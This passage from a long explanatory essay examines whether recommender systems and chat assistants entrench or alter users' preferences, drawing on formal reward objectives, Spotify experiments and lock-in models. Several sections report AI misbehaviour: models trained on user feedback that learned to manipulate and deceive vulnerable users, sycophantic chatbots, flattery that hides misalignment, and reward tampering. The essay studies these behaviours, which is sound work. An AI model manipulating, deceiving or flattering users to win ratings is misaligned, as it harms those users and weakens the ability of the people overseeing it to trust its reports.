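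Retraining can still help with part of the problem. Carroll and colleagues also work out the best policies for a system that replans at every step using the user's current reward function, which is like retraining continuously. If Bob has already been influenced, this system still keeps him that way. But if a friend reverses the influence, the system now leaves him alone. In practice, developers would have to collect the new labels before the old system influenced him again.

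*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) raises a similar worry about whole populations. It describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce those beliefs through what they generate, and then learn from the reinforced beliefs. The paper hypothesizes that this loop eventually leads a population to converge on false beliefs, and it formalizes the hypothesis with a Bayesian model. Training on newer data doesn't break the loop, because that data already reflects what earlier models told people. The Bayesian model can't show whether this is happening, which has to be tested empirically.

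### When a frozen target changes the user

Freezing the reward function might seem to remove any reason to change the user. Carroll and colleagues trace the idea to work on reward tampering, in which a system gains reward by altering how it is scored. In the running example of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent earns reward for bringing diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Its job would be easier if it could make rocks count too. Scoring all its plans by the current reward function removes that motive, because a plan that makes rocks count later still earns nothing for the rocks.

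A system trained on a frozen record of preferences can still have an incentive to change the user, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it. The initial-reward objective uses only his original preferences, so the best policy pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. As a poet, he rates each step at −10, or −200 over twenty steps, but the objective doesn't include this rating. Carroll and colleagues point out that the unhappiness in such examples can be made arbitrarily large.

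Here, optimizing for the frozen target moves Derek away from the preference it came from, because the outcome he most wanted would change what he wanted. A second example involves outright manipulation. Charlie aims to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, and the score under the frozen function rises from −1 to 0. But Charlie is now anxious and still short of his target, and he rates the same situation at −5.

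Fresh labels would help Derek, the unhappy poet, because he would ask the assistant to stop, and a system that kept replanning with his current preferences would do so. Retraining therefore works better when the system has made the user dislike what it is doing than when it has made him like it. Ruth's new ratings would reveal the problem if a service had made her tire of rock, but if it had given her an unwanted taste for gossip podcasts, her clicks would look like success.

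### Scoring by the user now or at the end

One alternative to freezing preferences is the real-time objective, which adds up R_θₜ, the user's evaluation of each step according to her preferences at that step. Showing Bob conspiracy content scores −100 on the first step, when he is still natural, and 100 on every later step. Over H steps this totals 100H − 200, compared with 10H for doing nothing, so influencing him scores higher when there are at least three steps. The final-reward objective instead evaluates every step according to the user's preferences at the end. Under this objective, influencing Bob scores higher even with a single step, because by the end he likes the content and gives it 100, whereas natural Bob would have given 10 for being left alone.

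The real-time objective can favour a change that no version of the user wants, when the changed user gives higher ratings to everything. In another example, the original user rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed user rates them at 25 and 20. Both would rather the system did nothing. Over five steps, doing nothing scores 25, while influencing the user for four steps and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85.

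A defender of the real-time objective could argue that if influenced Bob really is that much happier, the system has done him good. That argument requires his 100 and natural Bob's −100 to be on the same scale, but ratings people give at different times may not be. Natural Bob couldn't solve the problem by objecting more strongly, either. If he lowered his rating to −1,000 to outweigh his future self, influenced Bob could raise his own, and neither would have a reason to stop.

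The real-time objective does better than the frozen one for Derek because it counts his unhappiness as a poet, so the system leaves him alone. In the cooking game, it fails in the opposite way from the frozen objective. Each finished dish needs three onions, so a player who enjoyed carrying onions would have more to enjoy than one who enjoyed delivering dishes. The robot therefore has an incentive to block her from delivering dishes until she starts carrying onions and comes to like it.

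Experimental evidence supports the worry about training on users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, similar to a thumbs-up button. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This could easily go unnoticed in an average over all users. Simulated users may, however, be easier to manipulate than real ones.

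### How far ahead the system plans

Under the real-time objective, influencing Bob is worthwhile only if the horizon is at least three steps, so a shorter horizon would protect him. In general, a system trained on short episodes can't learn a plan that takes longer than an episode, and it has less time to make up the reward it initially loses by changing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for simple cases where the user has two cognitive states and can't return to the first. If the changed user would give a higher long-run average reward than the system could ever get from the unchanged one, changing the user scores higher under the real-time objective once the horizon is long enough.

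But a short horizon also leaves out later harms. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less afterwards, so a system that optimizes only for the next step chooses clickbait that a system with a longer horizon would avoid. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon could introduce other problems, though, such as a many-step strategy for making users addicted.

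The best horizon can also be hard to guess. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. After six steps, influence has earned −20 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 10, against 6 for doing nothing, but after 16 steps it has earned 15, against 16. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

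Developers may not know their system's horizon. Suppose Ruth's service always plays the track it predicts will lead to the longest listening session. It seems to look only one track ahead, but the length of a session also depends on the tracks that follow. Carroll and colleagues show that if the service keeps deploying and retraining such a system, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans the whole session.

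### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | What it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | What the user at the start would approve of | Locks Bob in if he starts influenced; keeps Derek in a life he dislikes |
| Real-time reward | What the user approves of at each step | Turns natural Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | What the user at the end approves of, looking back | Ignores all her earlier judgements, so it gives the freest rein to influence |
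| Natural shifts reward | What the user would have approved of at each step if she had developed without the system | Gives no credit for helping her improve on that course; still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | What the user approves of at each step, provided she develops as she would have without the system | Rules out helpful influence, and often leaves only inaction |
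| Myopic reward | What the user approves of at the next step only | Chooses clickbait; can make the system much less capable |
| Privileged reward | What one chosen version of the user approves of | Someone must choose the version, and serving it can still move the user away from it |
| ParetoUD | Only what every version of the user finds at least as good as inaction | Often allows nothing but inaction |

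ParetoUD is their own proposal, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as the user in state θ would judge it. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that can't be made better for one version of the user without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob, only inaction passes.

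The test might allow Ruth's service to introduce her to jazz if both the rock fan who asked for help and the jazz fan she became preferred that to no service. But Θ contains every version of her that some policy could produce, so if a bad enough series of recommendations could make her hate jazz, that version of her could also veto the introduction. Similarly, influenced Bob could veto a policy of teaching natural Bob to check his sources, even though influenced Bob exists only if the system creates him.

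No formula can be right in every case, because two cases can have the same rewards but different right answers. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired but does when she is energised, and her rewards in these two states are exactly those of natural and influenced Bob. A formula that rules out influencing Bob therefore also rules out nudging Diana. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise argues that we need to understand the mechanism behind a change in people's moral judgements before deciding whether a system should follow it.

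Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. Their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is slightly too strong. Inaction always passes the comparison with itself, but it isn't Pareto efficient when every version of the user prefers something else, as in Taylor's case. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should improve the user's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change her. For example, it should not create too much conflict between her short-term wants and long-term values, and she should endorse the whole course of events in retrospect.

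The second limit judges the outcome from the viewpoint of the user at the end, as the final-reward objective does, so the influence on Bob would pass it. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs, and Bob's protection would have to come mostly from these. Their framework is a sketch, and someone would still have to decide how to measure each kind of harm and how much to allow.

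Other work changes what the system is meant to serve. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population, and studies how the strength of alignment interacts with changes in the environment, differences between people and the structure of their social network. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences can't be the target for a general-purpose assistant, because they change and depend on context. They propose that the assistant instead meet standards for a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Such standards would give a developer grounds for refusing to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if he later enjoyed being one, but they would still have to cover harder cases like Diana's.

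### Does this show that reward models entrench users?

Carroll and colleagues offer the initial-reward objective as one possible interpretation of reward modelling. This interpretation fits best if developers learn a particular user's preferences, freeze them, and then train a system over long simulated conversations. Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns what a client wants at the start. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

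Carroll and colleagues classify standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a language model with a reward model, differently. If each token, or piece of a word, is a step, RLHF resembles the final-reward objective, because an annotator judges an answer after reading all of it. If each reply is a step, it resembles the myopic objective, because training usually rewards only the next reply. On the final-reward reading, the main danger is that the model learns to win the judge over by flattery, by sounding authoritative or by hiding information. The judge is usually a paid annotator, so the direct incentive is to influence annotators, not Ruth. They acknowledge that it is a stretch to treat an annotator's reaction to each new word as a change in preferences.

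A model trained on a frozen dataset can also account for changes in a user's preferences. To match training methods to their objectives, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system can tell what cognitive state a person is in, that people in the same state change in the same ways, and that training covers all the relevant states. If these assumptions held for Ruth's service, a model could learn from subscribers who had already moved from rock to jazz, and score jazz highly for her once she had made the same change. If the assumptions fail, the reward function is a mixture of judgements from different people at different times. Carroll and colleagues expect such a mixture would still reward some unwanted influence, but it needn't favour keeping each user as she is.

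The formal argument that training entrenches preferences is therefore strongest when a system is trained to plan over many interactions that can affect a user, using a fixed reward model of that user's preferences at one time. A chat assistant trained one reply at a time on pooled labels doesn't fit this description. It could still entrench Ruth's dislike of jazz if annotators had preferred answers that dismiss jazz and she kept getting such answers, but this would be a side effect, since the training wouldn't have rewarded the assistant for keeping her the same. A personal assistant trained on her old judgements over months of simulated conversation would be a greater concern.

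For recommender systems, the account gives as much reason to worry about unwanted change as about entrenchment. Carroll and colleagues match recommenders that use reinforcement learning to the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. This objective rewards moving Ruth towards whichever taste is easiest to satisfy, which means keeping her on rock if that is the easiest and changing her taste if gossip podcasts are easier. Most recommenders in use are closer to the myopic objective.

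The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Their results depend on the ratings chosen. If influenced Bob rated conspiracy content at 5 instead of 100, the real-time objective would leave natural Bob alone at any horizon, because 5 per step is less than the 10 per step he gives for being left alone. To apply the account to Ruth's service, we would need to know how its recommendations change people and how those people then rate the recommendations.

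## Finding out whether users are in fact kept the same

The worry about accuracy metrics combines three claims. For Ruth, these are that the test gives the all-rock system a higher score, that a service relying on the test therefore shows her more rock, and that her taste stays with rock or narrows as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the service might overrule the score after a live trial, or Ruth might tire of rock and look for jazz on her own.

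Studies of the third claim also measure different things. Many measure diversity, which is how varied one person's choices are, and others measure how much different people's choices overlap. Neither measure shows whether a person's choices have stayed the same. A listener who replaces all her rock with jazz has changed her taste completely, but her choices are no more diverse. Overlap can rise because people change, as when every subscriber moves to the same twenty hits.

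### From the score to what people see

Live scores can favour familiar items just as offline scores do. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) reports a one-week randomised trial with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version. When someone opened a playlist of songs from a particular decade, the service ranked the songs by popularity, by similarity to that user's tastes, or with a trained model. Users with narrow tastes played 25.66% more songs when the ranking used similarity rather than popularity, and users with broad tastes played 10.03% more. Skips also rose, but by less than 5% in both groups. A service that judges rankings by number of plays would therefore choose similarity over popularity. The trial didn't test whether anyone's taste narrowed afterwards.

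Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, argue that offline tests on held-out data also favour systems similar to the one running when the data was collected. The MovieLens ratings, for example, come from a site that recommends films by collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar histories. New systems of the same type will probably do well on that data. If Ruth's service uses such a test to choose its next system, it may pick one very similar to the old one, and she will go on seeing much the same music.

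These are reasons to expect the second claim to hold, but they don't show how large the effect is. Measuring it would require comparing what high-scoring and low-scoring systems show the same people.

### Simulated feedback loops

A feedback loop arises when a system learns from choices that its own recommendations influenced. In a simulation of this loop, researchers know each user's true preferences and can see whether they change. But the researchers also choose the rule for how preferences change, and the results depend heavily on it.

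In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, each of 100 users has a fixed liking for every item and picks one new item at each step. The user multiplies how much she expects to like each item by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's rank in the recommended list, so an item in tenth place counts for only 0.16 of her expected liking. She would choose a rock record in first place over a jazz record in tenth unless she expected to like the jazz record more than six times as much.

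Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knows everyone's true preferences. They paired similar users and measured how alike their choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. With a system trained only once, the pairs became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, then returned to the ideal level. With systems that retrained at every step, the pairs became more alike than under the ideal system and stayed that way, and users didn't enjoy the items more. The effect was generally strongest among users who benefited least from the recommendations.

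The simulation can't show that recommenders change or entrench preferences, because it doesn't allow either. But it does show that someone who saw only the logs of users' choices might wrongly conclude that their tastes had converged, when a better list would immediately have made their choices differ again.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, use a rule under which every recommendation changes the user. They study a bandit algorithm, which recommends an item, observes the response and updates its estimate of the user before recommending again. The algorithm treats her preferences as fixed, but each recommendation pulls them towards the recommended item:

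new preference = old preference + β × (recommended item − old preference)

Preferences and items are both lists of numbers. Suppose Ruth's preference is (0.9, 0.1) for rock and jazz, a jazz record is (0, 1), and β is 0.1. After the record is recommended once, her preference moves a tenth of the way toward it, to (0.81, 0.19). The value of β shrinks over time, because early experiences tend to affect people most and established tastes tend to settle.

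The outcome depends on how much the algorithm explores. If it recommends items entirely at random, every user ends up with the same preferences, the average of all the items, whatever her initial taste. If it always recommends the item it currently estimates to be best, the user comes to prefer that item to all others. Her early reactions, and therefore her initial taste, determine which item this is. In an example with three items, three users with different initial tastes end up with the same preferences when the setting that controls exploitation is 7, but with different preferences when it is 8.

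Heavy exploitation could therefore make Ruth's early love of rock last, which is close to entrenchment. But exploration influences taste too, since random recommendations would draw a contented rock fan towards an average taste she never asked for. Both results also rely on the rule that people come to like whatever they see. The simulated users of Krauth and colleagues, described earlier, could get bored instead. Lankireddy and colleagues mention another rule from earlier work, in which people accept recommendations close to their current views and reject the rest. Under that rule, a difficult free-jazz record might not draw Ruth towards jazz. We need data from real listeners to choose between these rules.

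### What people play on Spotify

The main study by Anderson and colleagues covers more than 100 million paying subscribers, who played songs about 70 billion times over 28 days in July 2019. Each song has a position in a mathematical space, where songs that often appear on the same playlists are close together. A user's listening is diverse if their songs are spread out in this space.

Nearly all users listened more diversely when they chose the songs themselves, for example by searching or using their own collections, than when the service chose. Users whose listening became more diverse between July 2018 and July 2019 got more of their music from their own collections, and less from radio and ready-made playlists, than users whose listening became less diverse.

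Both findings are correlational, as Anderson and colleagues point out. People may turn to recommendations when they want something familiar and search when they want something new. If Ruth's listening broadened as she moved away from recommended playlists, leaving them may have led her to jazz, or she may have already decided to explore it. The category of music chosen by the service also includes playlists compiled by human editors, not just by algorithms.

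Users' diversity scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.72 between one month and the next, and 0.56 after a year. Their tastes may have been less stable, because a user could switch from rock to jazz and keep the same score. We also can't tell from these correlations whether recommendations contributed to the stability.

*The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify*, by Mok, Way and colleagues, is a longer study with more mixed results. They followed 100,000 paying US subscribers from 2016 to 2019 and measured diversity, discovery (the share of plays that went to songs the user had never played on the service) and turnover (the share of a week's plays that went to songs the user hadn't played the week before). Diversity was only weakly correlated with discovery (0.19) and turnover (0.15). Listeners aged 18 to 24 discovered the least new music, yet their listening became more diverse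 over the four years. Turnover rose in every age group.

A researcher could therefore describe the same listeners as adventurous or narrow, depending on the measure. The rising turnover also counts against the idea that streaming generally leaves people playing the same songs. But the sample included only people who subscribed and stayed active every month, so it excludes anyone who quit because they were bored. The study also had no comparison group, so we don't know how these listeners would have changed without recommendations.

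### A randomised experiment with podcasts

Random assignment can separate the effect of recommendations from the reasons people use them. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed a two-week experiment with 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries, none of whom had played or followed a podcast on the service before. Everyone saw a row of ten suggested podcasts. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each user's music history and demographic details. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

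Personalised suggestions raised the number of podcast plays per user by 28.90%, mainly because more people tried one. To measure diversity, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy over 13 podcast categories:

entropy = −Σ s(c) × ln s(c), summed over categories c

Here s(c) is the share of a user's plays in category c. A user who plays only comedy scores 0, and one who splits plays evenly between comedy and news scores 0.69. Whether personalisation raised or lowered diversity depends on which users the comparison includes.

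| Users compared | Diversity with personalised suggestions |
|---|---|
| Those who played at least one podcast | 11.51% lower |
| Everyone, with non-listeners counted as 0 | 21.16% higher |
| Those who would have played one in either group (estimated) | 0.070 lower, where listeners averaged about 0.6 |

The first figure isn't causal, because personalisation brought in extra listeners who may have differed from the rest. The second compares the full randomised groups, but largely reflects the increase in listeners. The third is the best evidence that personalisation narrowed people's choices, though it relies on age, gender and account age capturing the relevant differences between people who would have listened anyway and those who listened only because of the personalised suggestions.

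Personalisation also made listeners less alike, by 5.96% on a measure of how far each person's mix of categories lay from the average. The opposite happened in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. Some of the difference may come from the control group, in which everyone of the same age group, gender and country saw the same ten podcasts.

The effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues conclude that short exposure to personalised suggestions didn't affect long-term listening. But the exposure was slight, because the row vanished as soon as a user played or followed any podcast. The later comparisons are also less informative, because Spotify gave all users the personalised version in late May, less than four weeks after the experiment.

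These users had no record of playing podcasts on Spotify, which is the main limitation of this evidence on whether recommendations keep people the same. The experiment shows that personalisation can concentrate people's first choices in fewer categories, but it doesn't test whether Ruth's service could stop her from moving on from rock after years of listening to it.

### Experiments that found little narrowing

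Holtz and colleagues describe two other field experiments with conflicting results. In one, by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, personalisation on a news site made each reader's choices less diverse, even in sections that weren't personalised. In the other, by Lee and Hosanagar, adding recommendations left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher but made choices less diverse overall. For example, if four people who each played a different record all start playing the same two, each person's listening is more varied, but the group now plays two records instead of four. Holtz and colleagues think the results conflict because the experiments differed in their algorithms, settings and measures of diversity.

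Evidence on political views is also mixed. In experiments published in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues showed people either balanced or slanted video recommendations on a site resembling YouTube, and found that the slanted ones had limited short-term effects on political attitudes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* cites randomised trials in which recommendations created echo chambers, along with studies that found otherwise, and notes that systematic reviews haven't reached a definite conclusion.

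Short experiments like these can rule out large, immediate effects, but not small ones that build up. Suppose recommendations moved someone by 0.02 points a week on a seven-point scale. A two-week experiment would have to detect a change of 0.04 points. If the effect continued at the same rate, it would reach about 2 points after two years. But it might fade, as the effects on podcast listening did, so we can't estimate the long-term effect by multiplying a short-term result.

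Entrenchment is especially hard to detect in a short experiment, because it shows up only if people in the control group change. In the survey by Li and colleagues, described earlier, few preferences moved far in two weeks. If Ruth would have kept preferring rock for another year anyway, a two-week trial would give the same result whether the service was entrenching her taste or having no effect.

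### Whether accuracy rewards predictable users

A rival hypothesis is that accuracy metrics reward systems for making people easier to predict, which may mean changing them. A test on stored data can't reward this directly, because the new system can't change the recorded choices it is tested on. A test can reward it when developers measure accuracy on people who are already using the system.

A prediction is performative if it alters what it predicts. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can start the withdrawals that make it fail. The theory of performative prediction writes D(θ) for the data that result from using a model θ:

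performative risk of θ = average error of θ on data from D(θ)

A model's risk can fall because the model fits people's behaviour better or because their behaviour becomes easier to fit. Repeated retraining may lead to a stable model, meaning one that does at least as well as any other model on the data that results from its own use. A different model might still have a lower risk if it were used instead, because its use would produce different data.

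Suppose 70% of the songs Ruth plays are rock and the rest are jazz, so a system that always guesses rock for her next song is right 70% of the time. If its recommendations raise her share of rock to 95%, it is right 95% of the time. It would do just as well by moving her to 95% jazz and always guessing jazz. The score rewards concentrating her listening in either genre, so it favours keeping her on rock only if that is the easier way to make her predictable.

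In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, the algorithm's estimate of a user's preferences eventually becomes accurate, even though its recommendations have changed those preferences. Developers who checked only the final match would think the system had learned what the user liked, and would see no sign that it had influenced her.

Measured accuracy can also rise without any change in taste. *Do recommender systems benefit users?* (Yeung, 2018) simulates users who each have one fixed taste. A user sometimes picks a product that suits that taste and otherwise takes whatever the system recommends. Yeung compared two versions of AUC, the probability that the system ranks a correct item above a randomly chosen one (0.5 is chance). The usual version counts an item as correct if it is in the hidden part of the user's record, and the other counts it as correct if it matches the user's taste.

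When users relied heavily on the system, its true score was about 0.5, but the usual score was much higher. Users had taken most of the hidden items because the system recommended them, so it was predicting the results of its own recommendations. In a version using MovieLens data, the usual score was highest where the true score was lowest. Giving extra weight to items users had chosen for themselves made the recommendations more accurate. For Ruth, this would mean treating a jazz record she searched for as better evidence of her taste than a rock track she let play.

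Both of these results are theoretical. To test them directly, researchers could randomly assign people to systems that push their predictions more or less strongly, then measure how predictable people's choices are when they choose without help. The podcast experiment provides some relevant evidence, because lower entropy generally means that a listener's next category is easier to guess. Personalisation seems to have made some people's listening more predictable, at least while the suggestions were there. The closest figure for unaided choices comes from plays that started elsewhere in the app. Among people who had such plays, entropy was 3.31% lower in the treatment group, but this comparison isn't causal either.

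### Flattering chat assistants

For chat assistants, the more direct evidence concerns flattery. In randomised experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed their conflicts with others with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who used the flattering one were less willing to repair the conflict afterwards. They also trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. The effects weren't limited to especially vulnerable people or those unfamiliar with the technology.

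In an exploratory analysis, the flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. People may have been less willing to make peace partly because the chatbot kept their attention on their own side.

These experiments measured both how people rated the chatbots and how the chatbots affected them. A developer who compared the two chatbots by user ratings would choose the one that left people less willing to make amends. The same user preference could also shape a model during training, since the experiments by Williams and Carroll, described in the previous section, showed that training on simulated users' feedback can produce manipulative behaviour.

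The results don't establish that flattery entrenches people's views. The experiments compared the flattering chatbot with one that more often raised the other person's perspective, so some of the difference may come from the second chatbot helping people reconsider. The participants also reported what they were willing to do, which may differ from what they later did. And people may be more defensive about a quarrel than about music. An assistant that agrees with Ruth that jazz is shapeless might well earn her trust, but these experiments don't show whether it would delay her learning to like jazz.

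### Lock-in across a population

In the Bayesian model from *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, each person privately gathers noisy evidence about an unknown number. An AI system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result to them. Each person treats this report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own belief, so she counts her evidence twice. The system then learns from her more confident belief, and the double counting continues.

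Whether this leads to a false belief depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI system gives each person's belief, λ₂ the weight each person gives the system's report, and N − 1 the number of people. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as it appears, and lower weights discount it. The group fails to converge on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and weights of 0.2 and 0.04, the product of all three numbers is 0.8 and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If people raise the second weight to 0.06, the product is 1.2 and the group settles on a false answer with growing confidence. The condition for lock-in looks easy to meet with millions of users, but people may give less weight to a report that pools more opinions. Fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge also work against lock-in.

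The paper also simulates 100 people with opinions on social and political questions, all played by a language model. The same model played an authority that the simulated people believed to be an expert, although it only summarised what they already thought. On one question, the group began in two camps and was close to unanimous after 200 rounds. The instructions told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but does not show that real people would respond the same way.

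The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower. The paper presents this as the first real-world evidence of such a loop. But in some cases the range grew over time, perhaps because people were finding more uses for the models.

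A drop in the variety of users' messages after a new release is weak evidence about what they believed. A release can change who uses a model and what they use it for, and someone who starts asking mostly for help with code will send less varied messages without changing her mind. Even if beliefs did converge, that wouldn't mean each user had stayed the same. Two camps can't agree unless at least one changes its view, so lock-in would involve first persuading many people and then making their new beliefs hard to change.

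## Deciding which changes should count in a system's favour

An evaluator who no longer treats Ruth's old preferences as the right answer still has to decide which changes in her should raise a system's score. If every change counted, a service would score as well for hooking her on gossip podcasts as for helping her to like jazz. *Moral Change or Noise?* distinguishes legitimate changes, which a system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, but it is hard to say what makes a change legitimate.

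### When words and behaviour conflict

Ruth says she wants to like jazz, but she plays rock. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, give two possible explanations for this kind of conflict. She may not understand her own desires, in which case the service should ignore what she says and go by what she plays. Or she may be dissatisfied with what she plays and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on her past will reinforce the habit. Ruth's log would look the same under both explanations, even though they call for opposite recommendations. Ekstrand and Willemsen list changing one's musical tastes among the cases where past behaviour doesn't seem to be enough.

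A log of user behaviour can be interpreted in several ways. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of someone who scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. They may enjoy such videos, or may find them eye-catching but a waste of time. They may have watched out of hatred, or not watched at all because their spouse was talking to them.

There is evidence for both explanations. Ekstrand and Willemsen cite a recommender engineer whose experience, at Netflix and elsewhere, was that behaviour is "almost always" a better guide than ratings. But people can also predict their own tastes well. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), users of the MovieLens site guessed how they would rate a particular film. A single guess predicted the later rating better than all the machine signals combined, and adding it to those signals cut the forecast error by a quarter.

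Brown also describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Although nobody paid them, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. These people seem to have wanted to behave differently, which is consistent with the second explanation. The evaluator has to ask Ruth to find out which explanation applies to her, and her answer may depend on when they ask.

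### A goal the user states in advance

Under the simplest standard, a system gets credit for moving a user towards a goal she set beforehand. Nobody else has to decide what is good for her, and the system can't get credit by giving her a new goal later. This works well if Ruth asks for help with jazz, gets it, and comes to like the music. The system gets no credit for the gossip podcasts because she never asked for them.

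A system could also earn credit for partial progress. Ekstrand and Willemsen borrow a psychological model that divides a change in behaviour into five stages: precontemplation, contemplation, preparation, action and maintenance. Someone in the first stage may need to become aware of a problem, while someone in the third may need a plan. Ekstrand and Willemsen also describe a recommender that ranks energy-saving measures by difficulty and suggests ones that suit the person's ability. Turning off the lights, for example, ranks as easier than buying an efficient washing machine. If a service ranked jazz records this way, an evaluator could check whether Ruth was moving on to harder ones.

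One problem is that people may not know what they are asking for. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they care about. One of her main examples is becoming a parent. Someone without children can't fully know what parenthood would be like, and having a child may change the values by which she judges her life. Her approval beforehand is therefore uninformed, however carefully she thinks about it.

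Learning to like jazz is a much smaller step, and Ruth can hear a few records before committing herself. Her service could also tell her how other rock fans felt after taking up jazz. Brown points to decision theorists who think it reasonable to ask what parenthood has been like for people with similar lives and personalities, though philosophers dispute this.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) explains why an uninformed goal can still deserve respect. An aspirant tries to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully grasp, as when a student takes a music appreciation class to learn to appreciate music. She acts on the understanding she has and expects it to improve as she learns. Ruth's remark on the settings page may be this kind of first attempt. If she discovers along the way that she really loves the blues, an evaluator who held her to the word "jazz" would count a success as a failure.

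### Approval after the change

The evaluator could instead ask Ruth afterwards, when she knows what liking jazz is like, which allows for welcome surprises. Brown describes how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. She could hardly have set this as a goal in advance. If she is glad to have found out, the recommendations deserve some credit, but they would get none under a standard based only on prior goals.

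But a system that changes a user can also make the user approve of the change. Bob, whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist in the earlier example, would approve afterwards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also warns that flattery may help a system hide its misalignment.

People can even come to approve of having too little. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives the standard illustration, a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and oppression, arguing that people who adjust their wants to what they can get may report being content when they are badly off. If Ruth's service shows her no jazz for a year and she then says she has stopped minding, her approval would count in favour of a system that had entrenched her taste.

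Ruth's preferences can change without anyone restricting or deceiving her. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that after people choose between two options, they often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. If Ruth was nearly indifferent between two playlists, she may end up pleased with whichever she picked.

Regret is also hard to interpret. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents a debate among executives at a fictional technology company about what their product should maximise. One proposes minimising the regret users feel when they review what they have done. Another replies that users might have regretted the alternative even more, and that someone without regrets may not know what they missed.

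### Approval at both times

Requiring the user to approve of a change both beforehand and afterwards deals with several of these cases. Bob's change fails because he objected beforehand. Derek wanted to be a poet, but his change fails because he disliked living as one. Ruth's change passes if she asked for help with jazz and is glad she got it. This rule is also much easier to satisfy than the formal one described earlier, which requires agreement from every version of the user that any policy could produce.

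However, the standard gives no credit for a surprise like House's. It can also accept a manipulated change if the manipulation came before the first question. If the assistant puts Ruth off jazz by calling it shapeless, she may ask for playlists without jazz and still be happy with that decision a year later. She has approved twice, but the assistant influenced her both times. The evaluator would need to know what she thought of jazz before she started using the assistant.

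### What the user wants to want

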